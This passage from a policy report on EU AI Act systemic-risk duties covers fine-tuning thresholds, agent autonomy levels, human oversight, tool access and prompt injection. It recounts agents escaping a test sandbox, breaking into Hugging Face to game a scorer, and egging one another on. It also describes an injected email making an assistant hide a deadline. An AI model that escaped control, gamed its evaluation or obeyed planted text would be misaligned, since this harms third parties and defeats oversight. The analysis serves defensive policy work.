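To triple the speed without more computing power, a company would need nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as research advances. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as fast.

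That agreement is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey of how staff use its models, partly because earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Cotra describes her estimate as very uncertain, and it would change a lot under a different assumption about the importance of experiments.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI does not prove that progress is faster. Many software companies now let AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to remain a bottleneck for work that is hard to specify, and thinks this helps them stay in control. METR's assessment partly addresses his objection, because it measured the models' progress as well as how much work staff had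 delegated. But its figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well they apply to other work.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures, and so thought the models might already have crossed the threshold by then. But according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

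Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, partly because it saw little point in stopping alone while competitors continued. It plans instead to keep logs of all critical development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It also told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026).

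These safeguards are voluntary. Whether EU law requires anything similar for an unreleased model depends on what counts as an "essential" internal process. A signatory of the Code could avoid the question by requiring a full assessment whenever it first uses a new model internally.

### How a finished model becomes more capable

Training fixes a model's parameters, but people can keep finding ways to make the model more capable afterwards. Better prompting requires the fewest resources. A user can ask the model to split a problem into steps, give it examples of good answers, or have it check its own work.

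More computing also makes a model more capable, because the model can reason for longer or make more attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Repeated attempts help only if the user can recognise a success. An attacker trying to break into a computer can do this easily, but a novice would find it hard to tell whether a biology protocol is correct.

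Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its attempts on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. At that rate, an attacker with five independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance could be much lower on a real network, where the first failure might alert the defenders.

Further training changes the model's parameters, usually for a small part of the original cost. In an early example, a little further training made the small model much better at school maths, but that didn't show whether cheap improvements would matter for difficult, dangerous tasks. The institute's 2026 study suggests they do, since a larger token budget alone helped models get further in the network attack.

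An evaluation at release can underestimate what people will later do with the same model if they run it with more computing power. The provider can limit computing power on its own servers, but not on anyone else's. Samwald and colleagues therefore include the amount of computing power used to run a model among the possible triggers for new tests.

### When a company that changes a model becomes its provider

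If a provider trains its own model further, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. If another company modifies the model, the Commission considers whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is met if the change used more than a third as much compute as the original training. A company that meets this threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of the changed model and takes on all the duties for systemic risk, including notification.

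The threshold is relative so that it treats large and small models equally. Training on the same data takes more compute if the model has more parameters, but a third of the compute always corresponds to roughly a third of the original amount of data. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This can be much stricter than the normal threshold, which is about 1.3 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

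Two hypothetical companies that change this model show the weakness of the test. The figures use the same rule as before, six operations per parameter for each token:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | General text in smaller European languages | Specialist material on dangerous viruses |
| Amount | 5.5 trillion tokens | 10 million tokens |
| Compute | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^19 |
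| Share of the original compute | 35% | Less than a millionth |
| More than a third? | Yes | No |

Company A becomes a provider, even though it may have done little more than improve the model's Estonian and Maltese. The compute test doesn't cover Company B's change, which may have made the model much more useful to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Training that removes a model's refusals can take similarly little compute. The Commission could still argue that Company B made a significant difference to systemic risk, because the one-third test is only indicative. It acknowledges that few changes pass the test at present and describes the test as mainly meant for the future.

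*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes judging whether a modified model is new by how much its behaviour has changed. A regulator could give both versions the same tests and compare either their abilities in different areas or their answers to individual questions. To save on testing, it could instead use facts about the change, such as the training method, compute and data, once experiments had shown how well they predict changes in behaviour. The study mentions further training that makes a model highly proficient in knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or makes it forget that knowledge.

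This approach fits the purpose of the law better, but it would be harder to apply. Someone would have to test every changed version on the right subject. Company B's model might score almost the same as the original on mathematics, law and programming, so comparing average scores would miss the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for how different a model must be, because they consider that a legal and political decision.

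Pacchiardi and colleagues also question one of the Commission's reasons for its rule. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a change above the threshold will affect systemic risk, which implies that the effects of smaller changes are easier to foresee. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can put a limit on how much a given amount of further training will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will exist soon. Under the compute test, however, Company B has no duty to assess its changed model for systemic risk, which leaves the assessment to the original provider, who may never learn what Company B did.

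## Autonomy as an ability and as a permission

A company can also make a model riskier without training it further, by letting it do more before anyone checks its work. The Code of Practice lists autonomy both as a capability, or ability (operating without human help), and as an affordance, or permission (the level of human oversight in a particular use).

### Five levels of permission

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as producing text. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels of autonomy for agents and name each after the role that remains for the user:

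| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before an important action |
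| 5 | Observer | The user can only watch, or switch the agent off in an emergency |

The paper's example is an agent that has to report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1, the user decides what to read and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent hands over a finished report. The model and its tools are the same at every level, so the developer can choose the level separately from the model's capability.

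*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, uses the same five levels. Engineers have had similar scales for decades, first for remote-controlled undersea work and later for self-driving cars.

An agent's official autonomy level may be a poor guide to its actual risk. Feng and colleagues point out that if a level 4 agent needs only one click from its user to do something dangerous, it is about as risky as a level 5 agent.

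They propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, given its tools and surroundings. An examiner would first let the agent attempt tasks alone, then add approvals, advice and finally joint work until it succeeded. But this test measures an ability, the least help an agent needs, and an agent that can do a job alone shouldn't necessarily be allowed to.

### What a time horizon measures

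The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and estimates how the model's chance of success changes with the length of the task, measured by the time people need. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the time horizon is the task length at which that chance equals a chosen level, usually 50%.

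METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and if that rate continues they will be about ten times as long in a year.

A 27-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days. It doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for that long. The model is usually much faster than the person, as METR explained in a note in January. METR also warned in the note that the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, it gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20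 hours.

A 50% success rate is also far from reliable. METR calculates horizons at 80% as well, and these are much shorter. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 and a half hours at 50% but about one hour at 80%.

METR's main tasks are easier to mark than much real work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

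These limits matter more for useful work than for misuse, because a hospital needs an agent that is right nearly every time, while an attacker can often try again after a failure.

### How errors compound

Long tasks are difficult partly because they give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%, but for a task of 1,000 steps it is again about 37%.

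This assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent with 99% accuracy per step that noticed and fixed nine out of ten mistakes would do as well as one with 99.9% accuracy that fixed none.

METR's results suggest that real agents don't have the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human work. If they did, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). For Claude Opus 4.6 that would be nearly five hours, but the actual figure was about one hour. The model failed more often on short tasks, and less often on very long ones, than a constant chance would imply. Some short tasks were probably too hard for it, and on long ones it may have had time to correct itself.

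Most failed tasks do no harm beyond the wasted time. Compounding errors offer some protection, since a harmful plan with many steps is also likely to fail. As agents become more reliable, they should have fewer accidents in a task of a given length. But they will also be able to complete longer attacks, and people will probably trust them with more.

### The argument that permission raises risk

An agent with more permission takes more actions, people review a smaller share of them, and harm can spread before anyone reacts. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 0.1% of them, or 10, are harmful. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions lets one through, while a tired reviewer who catches 20% lets eight through, only two fewer than with no reviewer.

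The careful reviewer is also unrealistic. Even at ten seconds per action, checking 10,000 actions would take almost 28 hours.

Reviewing only the actions that nobody can undo would be quicker. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that about 0.8% of the actions agents take through the company's API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the reviewer would check 80 actions a day and could spend five minutes on each. Finding those 80 is the hard part, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are important enough to need approval.

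### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for keeping people in control. They worked at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents later attacked. They define a fully autonomous system as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance.

More autonomy can affect accuracy, privacy, safety and security. A chatbot's false statement may only appear on a screen, but an agent can act on it, and every later step may then be wrong. Actions that seem safe individually can also be harmful in combination. An agent that uses a person's accounts can delete files or spend money without triggering an alert, because its actions look like that person's.

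The argument is strongest for agents that write new code. Developers can block dangerous functions if an agent can only use the ones they wrote, but they can't foresee everything it might do once it can write and run its own.

Mitchell and colleagues see real benefits in partly autonomous systems but no clear benefit in full autonomy. They recall that in 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm was exposed as false only because people compared different warning systems.

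Their case is weaker because they surveyed research and product claims and didn't measure how often harm occurs at each level. Their definition may also cover more than they intended, because many programming agents routinely write and run new code, even if a user approves each command. Such an agent is at level 4 or below on Feng and colleagues' scale. By contrast, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of published criteria, repeats the view that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet.

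The people who stopped the alarm in the missile example had a second source of information and a good reason to use it. A user who sees a line of code and an "approve" button often has neither, so the example gives weaker support for that kind of human control.

### How well people review an agent's actions

Constant requests for approval can make people less careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files, and over time users stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

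*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with Claude Code, and once in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

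In the example with 10 harmful actions a day, the testers would let nearly nine through and the automated check about one. Adding the testers to the check would hardly help, because they caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Together they would have blocked 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone whose files were at stake. Even after Anthropic improved the automated check, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research designed to get past it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

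Another option is to limit what an agent can reach and let it work freely within those limits. For example, an agent can run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep its mistakes from doing much damage outside. Someone has to adjust the sandbox whenever the agent needs a new ability, but the protection doesn't depend on a person staying alert. Letting an agent act freely in a sandbox can therefore be safer than requiring a hurried person to approve every action.

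### How people supervise agents in practice

As users gain experience, they give agents more freedom. In the February 2026 study, based on millions of interactions, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among experienced users, who had run roughly 750 sessions according to The Decoder, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

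Anthropic attributes this to people switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users also interrupt an agent to redirect it, so we can't tell from the interruptions how many dangerous actions users catch. Anthropic's later figures are better evidence that people still pay attention. Users approved 97% of requests to take single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command, and a bad plan is worth stopping early.

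The study also covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. These figures are rough, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could see only individual actions, not the rest of the customer's system.

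Permission can grow even when ability stays the same. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably explain part of it. Half of all turns still lasted less than about 45 seconds. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for many users, so people probably approve far fewer individual actions now.

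### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah officials are loosening oversight of a medical AI system in stages. The system, made by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that doctors review its decisions in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. According to the law firm Dinsmore's summary, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the first stage applies separately to each class of drugs, and random checks of about 10% of prescriptions follow later. The system is permitted only to renew medicines that a patient has already been prescribed.

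Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's system recommended in the first five months. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The sample was small, and neither figure would meet the standard for a similar pilot by Legion Health, whose system needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals before it can move to the next stage, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

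A staged approach catches common faults well but can miss rare ones. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 leads to a dangerous drug interaction. The chance of seeing at least one such case is about 2.5% in the first 250 renewals and about 12% in the first 1,250. Most of these cases would come later, when doctors check only a tenth of the prescriptions. The reviewers could also become less careful after seeing many correct renewals. Utah could test this by adding a few deliberately faulty renewals to the ones they review, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

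The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked in March for the program to stop, citing side effects and drug interactions. The program's oversight board consists of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. But some patients struggle to get renewals because of costs or a shortage of doctors, and going without medicine is also dangerous. The pilot should therefore be judged against the care these patients get now, including the renewals they miss.

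### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking exercises, in a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped and broke into some of the company's own research systems and then into Hugging Face's, where they obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data.

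Hugging Face found roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents took part, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI's security alert didn't come until 19 July.

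Ability was clearly necessary. The agents found and combined previously unknown security flaws, which a weaker model probably couldn't have done. They also shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, so each could build on the others' work.

The role of permission is less obvious, because OpenAI hadn't allowed these agents to use the internet or contact each other. But they could take thousands of actions without approval, and OpenAI wasn't running the monitoring it used for much of its other work. In effect they were level 5 agents in a closed environment, one of the few settings where Feng and colleagues think such agents may be justified. The environment's limits were too weak to contain the models, and nobody was watching closely enough to notice.

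The agents' goal was to pass the test. It had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had given some of the agents far more computing power for reasoning than its customers get, and they rarely gave up. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating. METR and Redwood found that the agents could produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could make it accept those answers. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't include the check they thought might reject their answers.

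Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Another hesitated because it had no authorisation, but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board. Requiring an agent to wait for approval doesn't work if the agent accepts approval from anyone.

The agents attacked because of their goal, succeeded because of their ability, and could continue for so long because they lacked oversight. Oversight was probably the easiest of the three to change. OpenAI had worked for years against this kind of cheating without eliminating it, and it expects many other models to reach similar ability soon. In later tests, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the main model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculated that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in,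 but this was the monitoring it had in August, after it had studied the incident.

People approving each action couldn't have kept up with these agents, so the monitoring has to be automatic. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the speed of the July attack, the agents could take another 150 actions in those 30 minutes.

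## Access to tools

Each of those actions would be a tool call, a request that a model writes and other software carries out. A language model on its own can only produce output for someone to read. Tools connect it to software, data, other models or machines, so they largely determine what an agent can do with its autonomy.

### How a model calls a tool

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's chatbot whether her flight is late.

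1. The airline's software sends the model her question together with a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, what it does and what inputs it needs.
2. The model writes a structured request instead of an answer, for example `flight_status(flight="XY 302", date="5 December")`.
3. The airline's software recognises the format, checks that it allows the request, and looks up the flight.
4. The software adds the result to the model's input as text, perhaps "delayed 55 minutes".
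5. The model either answers the passenger or requests another tool.

An agent repeats this loop, sometimes thousands of times. Only the software accesses the airline's database, and it can refuse a request however the model words it. But the result comes back to the model as text alongside the passenger's question, so whoever wrote that text could influence what the model does next.

### What different tools add

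| What the tool adds | Example | What can newly go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Web search, a company's files | The model reads false or planted text, or private data |
| Computation | Running a program it has written | Faulty or harmful code runs |
| Action in software | Sending email, paying a bill | The model changes something outside the conversation |
| Action in the physical world | Operating a pump or a laboratory robot | People get hurt or equipment breaks |
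| Memory | Notes that the model can read next week | A mistake or planted instruction affects later work |
| Other models | A specialised model that designs proteins | The model gains abilities it lacks, and errors pass between models |

Tools that retrieve information are hard to separate from tools that take action. A web search, for example, sends the search terms to another company's server, so an agent that has just read a confidential contract could disclose part of it in a search.

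Tools can also make up for what a user lacks. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, needed practical skill that a model can't easily supply. An automated laboratory that takes orders from software might supply some of that skill, if the laboratory accepted the order.

### The same model with and without tools

A model's access to tools is an affordance, which is distinct from its capability to use them well. A model may be good at choosing and combining tools but have none, or be bad at it and have access to a company's bank account. Training changes how well a model uses tools, but a customer can change which tools it has within hours, without retraining it.

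When OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it published results with and without tools, and the gain from tools depended on the task. On that year's AIME, an American school mathematics contest, o4-mini scored 92.7% by itself and 99.5% when it could run Python code, which removed nearly all of its remaining errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, o3's score rose from about 20% to about 25% when it could run code and browse the web, but it still got most questions wrong.

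Those tests measure how well a model answers questions, but tools can also determine whether a model can carry out a harmful action at all. Claude Mythos Preview took over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network by running commands on it. Without that ability, it could only have described the attack to someone else, who would have needed the skill and patience to carry it out.

In a more ordinary case, suppose a firm uses a model to read 2,000 supplier invoices a month, and the model copies the wrong account number from two of them. If the model only lists the payments in a chat window, a clerk makes them and may notice that a familiar supplier's account number has changed. If the model can pay the bills itself, both payments go out. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluation in a chat window would not measure the difference in harm.

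### How outsiders can steer a model

Strangers can also get text to the firm's model in this example, because anyone can send the firm an invoice. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something an agent will read while it works, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. The user usually doesn't see these instructions.

The attack is possible because a model receives the user's request and the stranger's document in the same form. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends and train the model to treat the contents as information, but the model applies that distinction imperfectly. For an injection to do damage, four conditions have to hold:

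- the agent reads something that an outsider can write or alter;
- the model treats the planted text as an instruction;
- the agent has a tool that can do what the text demands;
- nothing stops the action in time.

A chatbot without tools can meet the first two conditions if a user pastes in a planted document, but the worst result is usually a misleading answer.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a user who asks an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains planted instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the assistant follows the instructions and presents a normal-looking summary, and the user misses the deadline. The action is hard to spot because marking emails as read is part of the assistant's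 job.

Injections could also cause harm on a larger scale. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models, so someone who found one good attack could try it on many companies' agents at once. They also cite earlier research on worms, which are pieces of planted text that make an agent pass them on to other agents. Such a chain reaction would be much closer to the financial idea of systemic risk than the spread of harm down a value chain, though the research examined what is technically possible, not an actual outbreak.

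### How often injections succeed

In late 2025, 464 people tried to attack 13 models in a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI. The agents they attacked used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Roughly 3% of the attempts succeeded (8,648 of about 272,000). Dziemian and colleagues report success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign of it.

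Capability correlated only weakly with resistance to attack, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. A company therefore can't assume that moving to a more capable model will make its agents harder to attack.

Even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^100). At 8.5% per attempt, success would be almost certain. Real attackers should succeed less often per attempt, because the competitors could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and they don't estimate how often attacks happen.

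Smaller and cheaper models are often much worse at resisting attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, an average of 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised as judged by a model, and 15.4% as measured by simpler automatic checks. The model-judged rate was 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview.

An attack can also do damage when it fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75% of its tasks normally but only 52.6% when its input contained injections. The attacker succeeded in 8.4% of runs and the model openly refused in 0.1%, too few to explain the drop. GPT-5-Nano was equally hard to compromise, but its completion rate fell only from 65% to 63.3%, which suggests that a model can resist attacks without becoming much less useful.

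The type of harm matters too. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks that plant text in documents given to models that write compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o, and between 84% and 90% against three small open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never leaked data or dropped its original instructions. The published rates for four attack types against it were 5% or less, so another type must have succeeded much more often to bring the average to 10.7%. That type was probably falsification, where the planted text makes the model write something untrue, which succeeded every time against GPT-4o.

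These percentages can't be ranked against each other. The competition's percentage includes every attempt, even clumsy ones, while a benchmark usually reuses attacks its makers selected. The compliance study also used synthetic documents.

Developers defend agents by filtering their inputs and outputs, by training models to ignore planted instructions, and by designing the surrounding system so that a model that follows such instructions can do little harm. Reported results for new defences warrant some caution. Dziemian and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past defences that had reported an attack success rate of 0%. Testing against a fixed set of old attacks mainly shows whether the developer has seen those attacks before.

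Gray Swan therefore repeats its competition with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The harms in these scenarios include stolen private data, destroyed data and unintended payments. Gray Swan is also running a three-week public contest, with large prizes, to attack the agent software that companies use in production. This should give a better idea of the risk in real products, where the model is only one of the defences.

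### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group they call TraderTraitor. North Korea denies it. One step in the attack went through an AI tool that belonged to Binance.

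Binance published its account of the attack on 3 November. According to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a doctored copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets.

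In September, a fake recruiter interviewed a second engineer and had him download an "assignment" onto his work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software didn't detect. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, through which they took over the computers of the wallet engineer and a third employee. The wallet engineer's computer held a token, a kind of digital key, that let its holder install new software on Binance's servers. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) calls the AI tool a "springboard" to that token.

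Nine days later, the attackers logged on to the third employee's computer, used the stolen token and ran a script that sent money out of the exchange. The first withdrawals took four minutes. Binance received an alert about the large transfers and got about $2.85 billion frozen, but the thieves were still withdrawing funds nearly four hours after they began, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*.

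Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element of the Binance hack was that the victim had AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused passwords and an overly broad deployment permission, and says "none of it required a model". He also calls it the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. His company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in how people understand the attack, but his list fits Binance's account.

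The attackers apparently used the tool from an employee's computer, much as the employee could have done, rather than through prompt injection, which Muncaster's article never mentions. The employee, an engineer looking for another job, presumably had no right to control his colleagues' computers, yet someone using his computer could get control of them through the tool. If so, the tool had wider permissions than he did, and a tool limited to his own rights would not have given the attackers that control.

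The AI tool's contribution is harder to judge. Attackers who already control one computer inside a company often find a way to another, and these attackers had nine days left before the theft. Binance could also have lost the money through the overly broad token alone. The case is good evidence that a company's AI tools can become part of an attack, but weak evidence about how much they increase its chance of success.

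### Whether tools also reduce risk

Tools can also prevent harm. When a model searches for a medicine's current dose and links to the page, its answer is easier to check than one given from memory, and a model that uses a tool to run a calculation makes fewer arithmetic mistakes. Because each tool call is a structured request, software can log it, compare it with a rule and block it, which is much harder to do with a paragraph of advice.

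How much a model benefits from outside sources depends on who can write them. Search corrects a model's outdated knowledge by adding other people's text to its input, which also lets attackers inject instructions. In the compliance study, the documents that should have kept the models accurate were used to make them write falsehoods. A hospital's own list of medicines is therefore a much safer source than the open web, even if both give the same dose.

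Logs help investigators more than users. Dziemian and colleagues note that most agent products show a history of tool calls that is too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Automatic checks can process the whole history, and the one in Claude Code blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But an alert is useful only if it comes early enough, and Binance's alert about the transfers came after the money had started to move.

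Narrow permissions are the strongest part of the reply, because they work even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. Suppose the firm that pays invoices receives 20 invoices with planted instructions every month, and its account holds €2 million. Each successful attack empties the account, which the firm then refills. The firm can choose between the models with the lowest and highest attack success rates in Gray Swan's competition. It can also cap payments to new recipients so that no attack takes more than €500.

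| | Successful attacks a month | Average monthly loss without a cap | Average monthly loss with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that obeys 0.5% of attacks | 0.1 | €200,000 | €50 |
| Model that obeys 8.5% of attacks | 1.7 | €3.4 million | €850 |

In this invented example, switching to the better model reduces the loss by a factor of 17, while the cap reduces it by a factor of 4,000. An attacker might instead redirect payments to an existing supplier, which this cap wouldn't stop. The cap is still useful because a bank can enforce it exactly, and nobody can yet train a model to resist every injection.

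Restricting an assistant's permissions also makes it less useful. One that can't open messages from strangers is nearly immune to planted emails, but it can do almost nothing to handle an inbox. Companies will be tempted to widen permissions whenever a refused request annoys someone, and they may not narrow them again. Access to a calculator or a read-only list of medicines probably reduces risk on balance. Permission to make payments, install software or control machines increases risk, and limits can reduce the increase to a level a company can accept but can't eliminate it.

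### Who decides what a model can reach

The company that builds a product on someone else's model usually chooses what to connect to that model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) gives the example of a wearable device in which a model interprets signals from sensors. The model's provider may have trained it to use tools without knowing that anyone would connect it to a device worn by a patient.

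At the firm that pays invoices, control is split among more parties. The model's provider determines how well the model resists planted text. A software company may have built the payment agent. The firm decides which account the agent can use, and the bank decides which payments need a second confirmation. An employee may connect the agent to his inbox without asking anyone. Common standards make such connections easy. With the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, a developer can build a tool once and connect it to many models.

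A provider that runs the model on its own servers can see the list of tools, which is part of the model's input, so it could notice that a customer has added one for payments. It can't normally see the bank's limits or whether a clerk approves each payment afterwards. If the customer runs a downloaded copy, the provider can't see any of this.

The EU's duties on systemic risk fall on the model's provider, but under the Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues, signatories also consider "reasonably foreseeable" software around the model. Signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and downstream providers, which may involve agreements to share information about risks. When a signatory reviews its safety framework, normally at least once a year, it must consider how it expects people to use its models over the next 12 months.

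Under these rules, it is reasonable to expect a provider to train its model to resist injections, test it with common tools such as email, payments and a command line, and warn customers about combinations of tools that are hard to make safe. The provider could also refuse to serve customers who connect the model to a power station without safeguards. These measures apply to every product built on the model, which is the main advantage of regulating the provider.

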